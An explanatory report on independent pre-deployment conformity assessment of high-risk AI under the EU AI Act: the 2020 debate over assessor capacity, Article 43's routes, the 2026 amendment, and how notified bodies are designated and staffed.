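# Independent assessment of high-risk AI before deployment: expertise, workload and capacity

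## What outside assessment before deployment means, and the doubts raised in 2020

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product or system meets its legal requirements. The European Union has long used it for toys, machinery and medical devices. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends it to high-risk AI systems, which face strict requirements because of their use, such as in hiring, or because they are a safety component of a regulated product. Sometimes the company that built the system may do the assessment alone. In others, an outside assessor, meaning any organisation independent of that company, must examine the system before it is sold or used. Critics have argued since 2020 that too few people are able to do this work.

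### The ordinary case: a toy

EU law does not allow toys for small children to have loose parts that a child could choke on. To test for this, a European technical standard has the tester drop each loose part into a cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat. A part that fits entirely inside fails. The manufacturer runs this test and others, keeps the results in a file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy. If the manufacturer has followed the relevant standards in full, no outside body needs to examine the toy before it goes on sale. If no standard covers the toy, or the manufacturer has departed from one, an outside body must examine a sample.

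Standards like this one are called harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

Toys are easy to assess because any trained tester with the same cylinder gets the same answer, and the toy does not change after it leaves the factory. Face-recognition software is harder to assess because its error rate depends on whose faces are in the test and in what light, somebody has to decide how many false matches are too many, and the company may update the software a month later.

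The toy procedure is one of several. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes eight standard modules in EU product law, lettered A to H, which divide the work differently between the manufacturer and an outside body. The AI Act has its own version of the lightest module, internal control, in which the provider assesses itself without an outside body. Its heavier procedure, in Annex VII, largely matches a variant of module H.

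### Who does what

Under the Act, a provider is a company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An example is a company that sells its own face-recognition software to the operators of sports stadiums. The provider writes the technical documentation, which describes the system, its data, its tests and its risks. It also runs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products.

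If the law requires an outside assessment, the provider goes to a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated for this work. Many notified bodies are private firms, and they work under contract for the providers they assess. Scholars have criticised this arrangement.

Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which examines whether an assessor is competent for a given kind of assessment. Accreditation is its formal finding that the assessor is competent. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German body, describe such a body as a non-profit public authority. A separate notifying authority in each state designates assessors.

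Market surveillance authorities enforce the rules once systems are on the market, whether or not a notified body assessed them first. The AI Office, a Commission department, enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Centre for European Reform (2024) called this arrangement "a bewildering combination of authorities". An amendment of July 2026 made this slightly more complicated by giving the Commission itself responsibility for the pre-market assessment of certain systems that the AI Office supervises.

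### The steps of an assessment under Annex VII

The Act at present reserves this procedure mainly for some biometric systems, though parts of it also apply to AI inside products such as medical devices. In the European Commission's text of *Annex VII* the work runs in this order:

1. **Application.** The provider applies to one notified body of its choice, submits its documents and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another.
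2. **Audit of the quality management system.** The notified body decides whether the provider's procedures for design, development and testing satisfy the Act, and gives its reasons.
3. **Review of the documentation.** The notified body examines the technical documentation of the particular system that the provider wants to sell.
4. **Access to data.** Where relevant, and only as far as the task requires, the provider gives the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data, if need be by remote connection.
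5. **Tests.** The notified body may demand more evidence or more tests, and must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's do not satisfy it.
6. **Decision.** The notified body either issues a certificate, with conditions where needed, or refuses it with detailed reasons.
7. **Surveillance.** The notified body audits the provider periodically to see that it still follows the approved procedures, and may test certified systems again.

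The assessment is designed to rely largely on documents. The notified body starts with the provider's documentation and investigates further only where it leaves doubts. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting every other reasonable way to verify compliance, and it must give reasons for the request.

One quality management system can cover a whole family of products, so a provider with ten AI systems faces one audit of its procedures but ten documentation reviews. A failed assessment can create a lot of work for both sides. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. The same notified body also assesses later changes that could affect the system's compliance or purpose.

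No provider has yet had to go through this assessment, so the arguments about whether the scheme can work long predate any experience with it. Under the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What the Commission proposed in February 2020

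The idea first appeared in official form in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document dated 19 February 2020. The Commission wanted binding requirements for high-risk applications, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. An application would count as high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in its particular use. A hospital's appointment scheduler would normally not count, because its use poses little risk. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector.

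The Commission considered that "an objective, prior conformity assessment would be necessary" to enforce the requirements. It could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithms and of the data sets used in development. Where a product already went through a conformity assessment, the AI check would become part of it. Where no such assessment existed, the EU might have to create a similar one. The Commission suggested that notified bodies could carry out the assessments, and that testing centres should enable independent audits.

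The Commission saw some of the difficulties. It said that some requirements, such as the duty to inform users, are not suited to checks in advance. Systems that keep learning after sale "may require repeated assessments" over their lifetime. A system that failed because of its data might need retraining "in the EU", a condition that Annex VII does not include.

The Commission said little about capacity. It wrote that the EU "enjoys excellent testing and assessment centres" and should develop its capacity in AI as well, and elsewhere in the paper it promised action on skills shortages. The chapters on enforcement and governance contain no estimate of how many systems would need an assessment, how long one would take, or how many people could do it, and critics focused on this gap.

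### The objection from ITIF

Nigel Cory, a trade policy specialist at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, replied in June 2020 with the *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper*. Cory doubted that a legal system and testing infrastructure built for physical goods, "like toys", could handle AI. The practical part of his objection contains several claims, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

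One doubt was about skill. Assessors need statistics and programming to judge a dataset or an algorithm, and Cory argued that the existing bodies lack people with both. In ITIF's view, the Commission simply presumed that notified bodies were competent. A body that lacks statisticians can in principle hire some, so this claim is as much about the labour market as about the bodies.

Another doubt is that no criteria exist. Even a skilled assessor needs something to assess against, and in 2020 nobody had agreed on an equivalent of the choking cylinder for, say, the fairness of a hiring tool. Later events give Cory some support. When EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, their reasons included the late preparation of standards and delays in setting up the national framework for conformity assessment. But a delay in preparing standards doesn't show that they are impossible to write.

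Another doubt concerned the volume of work. Cory pointed out that developers produce tens of thousands of new algorithms each year. That figure is too high as an estimate of the assessors' workload because it counts algorithms of every kind, while the Commission wanted prior assessment only for high-risk applications. But the Commission also mentioned repeated assessments, which would add to the workload because a system would be assessed again after each important change.

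From these claims Cory predicted backlogs. A backlog grows when applications need more assessor-days (working days of one qualified assessor) than the available assessors can supply, so the prediction depends on both the skill and volume claims, and on how long each assessment takes. As a precedent, Cory pointed to the EU, which was then introducing stricter rules for medical devices and, ITIF reported, had too few standards and too little testing capacity for them.

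ITIF would probably have opposed the scheme even if there had been enough assessors. It considered the whole plan overly cautious and argued that market forces would stop many flawed systems before they spread widely. It also saw the plan as a trade barrier, because only bodies located in an EU member state could do the compulsory tests, so a foreign company could not rely on a report from a laboratory in its own country. Cory expected this to reduce trade, hurt small and medium-sized firms most, and encourage other countries to use the same method against European exporters. The submission also warned that assessment might lead to compulsory disclosure of source code. ITIF accepted that there "may well be a role" for some government-approved testing of certain applications, but wanted much more research and international cooperation first.

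These trade arguments have no bearing on whether assessors can do the work, but they help explain why ITIF gave the practical problems so much weight. A second submission from the same month, *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper* (Chivot, 2020), called the proposed controls "onerous and counterproductive". It should not count as independent support, because Chivot wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF.

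### The case for an outside check

The Commission itself argued in just two sentences that independent assessment would increase trust and ensure objectivity, and that it could make the authorities' work easier. A market surveillance authority can investigate more easily if a competent outsider has already examined the file, the data and the tests.

*Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), written by a group of academics, several of them at Cambridge, made the argument at more length. It urged the Commission to keep the proposal and not weaken it, and gave three reasons why self-assessment is not enough. First, small firms would each have to build their own assessment system, which puts them at a disadvantage. Second, developers are often not experts in the harm their systems could do. Third, self-assessment has failed before.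 The academics cited Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon, and wrote that such companies should not be "marking their own homework".

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised test conditions and cut emissions only then. An independent laboratory running the same standard test would have got the same clean result. Independence removes a motive for the assessor to cheat, but it does not by itself make the test good.

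Their second reason directly addresses Cory's argument. Both sides accepted that many organisations lack expertise. Cory concluded that the EU should not make a legal duty depend on it, while Belfield and colleagues concluded that it is better to build up expertise in dedicated, independent centres than to expect every developer to have it. Pooling expertise saves effort where a few specialists can serve many clients, but it also means that all those clients have to wait for the same people.

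The supporters partly accepted the doubts about criteria. They called the requirements practical, but asked the Commission to specify terms such as "sufficiently representative" data and to supply clear benchmarks for them. They also expected that tests against benchmarks would often be enough and that the training data would need review only in some cases, which would reduce the workload. But they wanted no exemption for systems already in use, which would have greatly increased the workload because every existing high-risk system would also have needed an assessment. The legislators instead exempted most systems that are on the market before the new rules apply, until their design changes significantly.

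Another response, GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, supported the Commission's general approach on the ground that accidents and misuse would erode the trust that the European AI industry depends on. That is a reason to want effective checks, but it doesn't establish who should perform them.

### What the consultation found

The Commission collected views from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and received 1,215 responses to its online questionnaire, 84% of them from EU member states, as well as more than 400 position papers. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) gives these results for the question of how to make sure that AI is trustworthy:

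| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A combination of checks before and after market entry | 62% |
| External assessment of high-risk applications before market entry | 28% |
| Self-assessment before market entry | 21% |
| Checks after market entry only | 3% |

The figures of 28% for outside assessment and 21% for self-assessment do not show that respondents preferred the first to the second. The figures for all the options add up to 114%, because respondents could choose more than one. Belfield and colleagues, for instance, chose external assessment, surveillance after market entry and the combination of the two. The most popular option also does not specify who performs the check before market entry, so it could suit both a company that wanted to assess itself and then answer to the authorities and a campaign group that wanted an independent laboratory.

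The respondents also chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. The mix of groups affected the totals. On a related question, 56% of citizens saw a need for new legislation, compared with 19% of business respondents. The Commission calculated most percentages without counting participants who skipped the question, which can greatly change the result. It reported 59% support for its definition of high risk, but only 449 of the 1,215 participants had answered, so about 265 supported it.

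In written comments, business respondents preferred self-assessment and feared a burdensome procedure. Civil society organisations wanted independent bodies involved but commonly worried that the authorities would lack resources, so supporters of the scheme also had doubts about capacity. Academics suggested standardised datasets for validation. Some respondents thought that AI needs continuous assessment, which would take more assessor-days than any other option.

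### Which claims evidence can settle

A consultation could not resolve these disagreements, because most depend on facts that nobody had in 2020. Whether Cory was right about skill depends on whether notified bodies can find and keep people able to judge data and models. The claim about criteria would be hard to defend if competent assessors regularly reached the same verdict on the same system. The size of the queue depends on how many systems the law requires an outside assessor to examine, how long each examination takes and how often an updated system must be examined again. Supporters also have to show that an assessor paid by the provider will find faults that the provider has missed or would rather not mention.

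## Deciding which systems need an outside assessor

Most providers of high-risk AI systems may assess their own systems. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, whether a provider must use an outside assessor depends mainly on why its system counts as high-risk.

AI that is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, counts as high-risk only if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Other systems count as high-risk if their use falls into one of eight areas in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can claim an exception for a system in one of these areas if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, and must document it and register the system.

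### Article 43 step by step

A provider with a high-risk system can find its route by answering these questions in order:

1. Does one of the product laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I cover the system? These include the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. If so, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that law and shows compliance with the AI Act as part of it. This applies even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
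2. If no such law applies, is it a biometric system? The Act means systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or infer their emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can adopt), may choose between internal control and a notified body. Any other provider must go to a notified body.
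3. Does the system have one of the other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams? Then the provider uses internal control, whether or not standards exist.

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. Article 43 does not apply to AI in cars, aircraft and other products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I. The EU plans to add AI requirements to those laws instead.

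### A face-recognition system, a hiring tool and a diagnostic device

Suppose a company sells face-recognition software that picks out banned fans at stadium gates. No product law in Section A covers it, so whether the company needs an outside assessor depends on the available standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. The company cannot yet follow standards for accuracy or data, so it would have to go to a notified body. If the missing standards appear before its duties begin in December 2027, it may assess itself instead, even though the software and the risk to the fans would be the same.

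The rule resembles the one for toys. A precise standard leaves less to judgement, so the law lets the manufacturer run the test. But this approach will only work for face recognition if the AI standards turn out to be about as precise as the cylinder test for choking hazards in toys.

Employment is one of the uses in Annex III, so a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management system and technical documentation and declares that the tool complies. No notified body takes part, even if there is no standard for fairness. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format would probably fall under the exception for narrow procedural tasks and need no conformity assessment.

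A manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in scans must start with the Medical Devices Regulation, which sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software belongs in class III if doctors use it for decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices in class IIa and above generally need assessment by a notified body, and that requirement also makes the AI in them high-risk under the AI Act. For a class III device, the manufacturer can choose either an assessment of its quality system and technical documentation, or an examination of a representative device followed by checks on the devices it produces. Either way, the notified body must also assess compliance with the AI Act's requirements.

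The hiring tool may affect far more people than the scan software, but only the scan software needs an outside assessor.

### Why the legislators treated products differently

The legislators limited outside assessment for systems unrelated to products, "at least in an initial phase", and made biometrics the only exception. They give their reason in the European Commission's text of the Act's *Recital 125*, which cites the "current experience of professional pre-market certifiers" in product safety and the different kind of risks these systems pose. This probably means that certifiers know how to judge whether a machine could injure someone, but know much less about whether a hiring tool discriminates. The legislators' reasoning comes close to accepting Cory's 2020 claim that the existing bodies lacked the right skills.

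It doesn't explain the exception, though, because product certifiers have no obvious advantage in face recognition. In 2021, the Commission described remote biometric identification in public places as highly controversial, and that controversy may be the better explanation.

Before it proposed the Act that year, the Commission had considered whether providers should check all high-risk systems before sale, outside bodies should check them all, or the law should split the work between them. It thought providers could reasonably check everything themselves if authorities enforced the rules strongly afterwards, because regulation was at an early stage, the technology was changing quickly, and auditors were only starting to build up expertise. But it chose to split the work because many products that might contain AI already went through outside assessment, and it did not want to disrupt that.

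The Commission also considered a lighter scheme for systems that threaten people's rights but not their safety. Their providers would only have had to supply documentation and information, while users managed the risks. The Commission rejected this because the way a provider designs a system affects rights as well as safety.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

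### How older product laws decide the matter

Most of the product laws in Section A are older than the AI Act and were not written with AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues tabulated which assessment procedures these laws allow for which kinds of product. They found that all eight standard modules are used, but that module H1, which most resembles the AI Act's Annex VII procedure, is rarely available except for lifts and cableways. For many other products, the manufacturer can choose a procedure in which the notified body examines the product but does not audit the manufacturer's quality system.

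Jacobs and colleagues object that this way of classifying systems ignores the risk that AI adds. Suppose a law lets manufacturers assess a simple product themselves because little can go wrong with it. If a manufacturer gives an AI system control over the product's safety, the AI does not count as high-risk, because the product still needs no outside assessment. Germany's TÜV association, whose members are paid to test and certify products, had raised this problem in 2021. Some product laws address part of it. The EU's Machinery Regulation, for instance, requires an outside assessor for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning.

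The most serious gap Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices, which are made to a prescription for one patient. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the only custom-made devices that need a notified body are class III implants. Software made for one patient could therefore inform life-or-death decisions without counting as high-risk under the AI Act. Its provider would avoid the Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, as well as assessment by a notified body. They think legislators probably did not intend this, and the 2026 amendment did not correct it. Few AI systems are likely to qualify today because most medical software serves many patients, but the gap could grow if personalised medicine does.

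Another problem concerns products, such as toys, that need an outside assessor only if the manufacturer has not followed harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act would not treat an AI safety component in a toy as high-risk, because the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment by following the standards. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading. Article 43 lets such manufacturers assess their own products only if they also follow harmonised standards covering all the AI requirements, and that condition would be pointless if the products were never high-risk. On Jacobs and colleagues' reading, many more products count as high-risk, including toys and some boats.

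The amended Article 43 fits their reading. It states that a product's high-risk status does not take away the manufacturer's option to rely on harmonised standards, which assumes that high-risk products can have that option. On this reading, more products would have to meet the AI requirements, but not all of them would need a notified body.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The official text of the EU amendment records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. These dates should take precedence over the European Parliament's timeline, which gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

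It postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also rewrote Article 43(3), the paragraph on AI in products, and the final version differs from what the Commission had proposed in 2025:

| Version of Article 43(3) | Audit of the quality management system | Examination of the data and the AI system |
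|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Only if the product law requires it | Required |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | Required | Only if the product law requires it |
| Adopted amendment, 2026 | Required | Required |

The proposal would have fixed one weakness but created another by reducing outside checks on AI systems and their data. BSI (2026), a certification company with its own notified body, objected that notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test the datasets behind AI in products, so bias or missing data might go unnoticed. BSI had a commercial reason to object because it sells this kind of work, but Jacobs and colleagues, who work for an accreditation body, made a similar criticism. Some product laws offer a procedure based only on quality assurance. Under the proposal, a manufacturer using that procedure could have had an AI system approved without anyone outside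 the company testing or inspecting the system itself.

The legislators kept the new audit, restored the examination of the data and system, and added the periodic surveillance that Annex VII requires after approval. These changes answer the main criticism but require more work for each product than either earlier version did. Manufacturers can reduce the duplication by including the AI procedures in their existing quality system. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act.

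Moving machinery from Section A to Section B also reduces the number of products that come under Article 43. A manufacturer of factory robots will follow the Machinery Regulation alone, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Some members of the European Parliament had proposed moving the other product laws too, which BSI opposed because it feared fragmented rules and a smaller role for notified bodies. The legislators moved only machinery. The Machinery Regulation has its own requirement for outside assessment, so much of this work will remain, and the same specialists may do it under a different law.

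The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would qualify, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not. AI also no longer counts as high-risk merely because it is in a product that needs outside assessment for radio interference alone.

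The Commission's new responsibility for systems under the AI Office will probably not reduce notified bodies' workload. One such system might be an emotion-recognition tool whose provider also built its underlying general-purpose model. If the tool needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. Under the proposal, according to BSI, the AI Office "may entrust" the assessment to notified bodies. Under the European Union's final text, the Commission "shall entrust" it to them, and the provider pays them directly.

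### How many systems would need an assessor

The Commission estimated in 2021 that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. This was an informed guess, made before the legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses and based only on the reasoning that such uses would be the exception.

Under the estimate, 500 to 1,500 of every 10,000 AI systems are high-risk. The Commission expected only some of these to need an outside assessor, mainly AI in products and remote biometric identification. To calculate the cost, it assumed that 5% of all AI systems, or 500 in 10,000, would need one. That is probably too high, because if only 5% of systems are high-risk, every high-risk system would go to an outside assessor, which is not what the Commission proposed.

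These figures are a poor basis for planning staffing, partly because the list of product laws and the definition of a safety component have changed since 2021. It is also unclear what counts as one system. The Commission noted that many AI applications are each built for a single customer, often with different training data. If a company adapts its diagnostic software separately for 50 hospitals, assessors might have to examine one system or 50, depending on how much the versions differ.

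Standards could considerably change how many systems need an outside assessor. If harmonised standards covered all the requirements for biometric systems, every provider that followed them could choose internal control, and the law would not require anyone outside the product sector to use a notified body. Some providers might still choose one to reassure customers. If the standards are late or incomplete, all providers of new biometric systems will have to apply to notified bodies at about the same time.

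The exemption for systems already on the market will also hold down the number of assessments at first. The amendment clarifies that a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without an assessment, as long as the model is unchanged. This gives companies a reason to release products shortly before December 2027 or August 2028. The exemption is only temporary for systems for public authorities, whose providers must comply by 2 August 2030.

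### Should more systems go to an outside assessor?

Consumer groups wanted a broader rule from the start. In *Compliance with AI-rules* (2022), vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, asked for outside assessment of every high-risk system in Annex III unless the provider had complied with all the relevant harmonised standards, in which case the provider could choose. In effect, this would have extended the biometric rule to hiring, credit and everything else on the list. The federation also wanted lower fees for small and medium-sized companies and the option of an outside assessment for any provider, whatever the level of risk.

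This proposal would have created the most work for notified bodies just as they were starting to recruit. While standards were missing, every provider of a hiring or credit tool would have needed a notified body. Once the standards were complete, the compulsory work could have fallen sharply. Notified bodies would have found it hard to hire permanent staff for demand that might not last.

Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, go further and recommend mandatory independent audits. They argue that self-certification conflicts with basic principles of independent oversight, especially in education, employment, migration and law enforcement. They also want to involve the people a system affects and to repeat audits periodically. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain from such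 a rule, but most of the others are academics.

vzbv and Berendt and colleagues disagree about standards. vzbv would accept self-assessment by a provider that follows every relevant standard. Berendt and colleagues distrust the standards themselves, because private organisations write them and large companies have the most influence there. If they are right, a provider could follow a standard perfectly and still treat people unfairly, and an outside assessor who checked only against that standard might not notice. Their argument therefore requires better standards as well as more assessors.

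Companies that prefer self-assessment cite cost and delay. A provider using internal control can sell its system as soon as it finishes its own checks, while one that needs a notified body has to wait for an assessment and pay for it. The Commission acknowledged in 2021 that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, which have fewer products and customers to spread them across. Lower fees would reduce the cost but would not shorten the wait.

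A provider that assesses its own hiring tool must meet the same rules on data, documentation and human oversight as the provider of a face-recognition system, and a market surveillance authority can investigate it later. But internal control is less independent and provides less checking over time. Jacobs and colleagues point out that it includes only a one-time assessment of the quality system, whereas Annex VII requires periodic surveillance. If a hiring tool becomes more biased after a year in use, the provider or an authority has to discover the change.

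The case for self-assessment therefore depends on how well the authorities do their job. The Commission stated this assumption in 2021, when it described authorities with enough money and new powers that would carry out systematic checks. Five years later, the legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules. Until those authorities are working, few checks will catch a provider that assesses itself badly.

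A shortage of qualified assessors is a good reason to start with a narrow scheme, but a narrow scheme also gives companies less incentive to train more assessors. BSI says it is already investing in AI expertise, but it has warned that long uncertainty about when the rules apply would discourage such investment. Notified bodies could also invest less if they cannot tell whether the Commission will ever extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses.

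## Approving assessors and finding qualified staff

Before a notified body can assess AI systems, a member state has to check its competence and designate it. A shortage of assessors can therefore arise because too few people can judge AI systems, or because those people work for organisations that no state has approved yet. Either problem delays providers. Training more specialists will not shorten the delay if authorities are slow to approve the bodies that employ them, and authorities cannot approve a body that has no specialists.

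### From application to designation

Designation takes these steps:

1. A member state names a notifying authority. Every state had to do this by 2 August 2025, according to the German government's bill on the AI Act, which the Bundestag, the German parliament, published.
2. An organisation applies to the authority and specifies which types of AI system it wants to assess.
3. The authority checks whether the applicant meets the Act's requirements. The usual evidence is an accreditation certificate. An applicant without one needs other documents that prove its competence.
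4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and describes the assessments that the body would carry out. If there is no accreditation certificate, it must also explain how it will monitor the body.
5. The Commission and the other states can object. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 30*, part of a website that reproduces the Act, they have two weeks if the body has an accreditation certificate and two months if it does not. After an objection, the Commission consults the states and the body involved and decides whether the approval is justified.
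6. If nobody objects, the body can start work. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list.

Two weeks is too short for another country to examine a body's staff and methods in depth, so the quality of the check depends mostly on the home authority and its accreditation body. Providers can choose their notified body, so one lenient authority could affect the whole EU market.

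A designation covers only certain types of AI. The July 2026 amendment added a list of codes for these types, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV*. Some codes stand for a product law or a biometric use, and others for a technology, such as generative AI or machine learning on images or text. A body that wants to assess the stadium face-recognition software would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably also the one for image and video. Software that looks for tumours in scans would share the image code but have a different code for the law that covers it. Another code covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI.

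The codes should stop a body whose only expertise is in spreadsheet data from certifying a face-recognition system. They also make the total number of notified bodies a poor measure of capacity, because the EU could have thirty bodies but only two that are allowed to assess a particular kind of system.

### What the law requires of a notified body

*Article 31*, as published by the European Commission, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. They also may not do consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The provider still chooses and pays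 the body, as the next section discusses.

Staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the notifying authorities. The body also needs liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessments itself. The Act sets no minimum amount of cover. Insurers have no history of claims over AI Act certificates, so they may find this cover difficult to price.

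The Act is demanding but vague about staff. A notified body must have "permanent availability of sufficient administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel" with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. It can hire outside experts, such as a university laboratory, for some tasks, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work.

The AI Act does not specify a degree, years of experience or team size. The Medical Devices Regulation, by contrast, requires anyone who reviews devices for a notified body to have a relevant degree and four years of professional experience, including two with the type of device or technology under review or its scientific aspects. If authorities applied a similar rule to AI, a graduate who started work in early 2027 would not qualify until 2031, years after the AI Act's duties begin. Notified bodies would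 have to recruit people who already have the experience, many of whom build AI systems for a living. Those who moved to a notified body would have to leave their old jobs and could not advise providers.

The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act (available on IPEX, a document exchange site for EU parliaments) included a plan for guidelines, which may give more detail on the competences of assessors and how states designate them. Without guidelines, authorities in different countries may disagree about what counts as sufficient staff. But if the guidelines were very strict, fewer bodies would qualify in time.

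### What accreditation certifies

Accreditation bodies judge assessors against international standards. Three of these are relevant to AI:

| Standard | Type of assessor | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | This product meets these requirements |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | This company has sound procedures and follows them |
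| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | This particular item, design or installation complies, often on the inspector's professional judgement |

The preferred standard for the AI Act is 17065, because an assessment under Annex VII has to end in a decision about a particular system. A body accredited only under 17021-1 could confirm that the stadium software company has good testing procedures, but not that its software's error rate is acceptable. An inspection body could examine the software itself, but 17020 is not designed for certifying a product and then monitoring it.

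Under 17065, a body can combine tests, inspections and audits in one evaluation, but it must also meet the relevant parts of the standards for those activities. For example, a body that audits quality systems as part of its AI assessments must meet the relevant parts of 17021-1. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must review the results and make the decision, so even a simple assessment needs a second person who understands the subject.

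These standards require competent staff, but none of them specifies what an AI assessor should know. Somebody still has to define competence in, for example, testing a face-recognition model. The accreditation body also needs experts who can judge whether an applicant's specialists are good enough, and it has to recruit them from the same labour market as the notified bodies.

### The team that one assessment needs

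The Act does not prescribe a team, but its requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and so on imply one. For the tumour software, the assessors would need roughly these skills between them:

| Expertise | What the person must be able to judge |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Whether the training method suits the task, and whether the documentation describes the model that the company actually sells |
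| Statistics | Whether the tests included enough patients, including enough from smaller groups, to support the error rates the provider reports |
| Field of use, here radiology | Whether the diagnoses used as correct answers are reliable, and which missed tumours would do the most harm |
| Cybersecurity | Whether an attacker could tamper with the training data, the model or the scans |
| Fundamental rights | Whether differences between groups of patients amount to discrimination, and whether the use of their data respects their privacy |
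| Quality auditing | Whether the company's staff follow its written procedures for testing, changes and complaints |

One person may cover several of these areas, but many findings need more than one kind of expertise. Suppose the software misses 8% of tumours in men and 12% in women. The statistician can work out whether the difference could be due to chance. The radiologist knows whether the additional missed tumours are dangerous, and the machine learning specialist may be able to trace the problem to the training data. The rights specialist has to consider whether the difference is lawful. A team without one of these people could easily approve the software for the wrong reason.

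Some specialists are easier to share than others. A statistician who has finished with the tumour software could work on the stadium system next, but the radiologist could not contribute much there. A body that assesses many kinds of AI therefore needs a core of technical staff and a long list of experts in particular fields. A small body with few clients would struggle to keep all of them busy.

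### Evidence on the supply of assessors

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini made an early attempt to count the people in this field. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended formally evaluating auditors, and possibly accrediting them. The list shows roughly how small the field was, but it is a poor guide to the number of potential assessors because it included people whose work was merely relevant to audits, and the field has grown since.

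The UK government's figures are larger. In 2024 it estimated that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance, a broad term for services and tools that check whether AI systems are trustworthy. These firms employed about 12,500 people, but only 84 firms specialised in AI assurance. Much of this market consists of consultancy and software tools, and a firm that advises providers on their high-risk systems could not also certify those systems under the EU's rules. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government still listed a lack of skills among the main obstacles to the market's growth. It planned to bring together experts to write a code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires. If the profession has not yet agreed on which skills it needs, the number of people working in it does not show how many are qualified.

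The notified bodies for medical devices are more confident about their skills. In its April 2025 position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, their association, Team-NB, expected "a smooth building of capacities" for the AI Act. Its members had been assessing AI in medical devices for years under the existing law. Team-NB thought the main difficulties would be administrative and legal.

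This is evidence against Cory's claim that the existing bodies lack the necessary skills, but it comes from the bodies themselves. It also applies only to medicine, and experience with tumour software doesn't qualify anyone to judge emotion recognition. Even within medicine, Team-NB wanted more guidance on fundamental rights, because the device laws focus on health and safety. It also expected some of the Act's other requirements, such as those on human oversight and logging, to need extra attention from its members.

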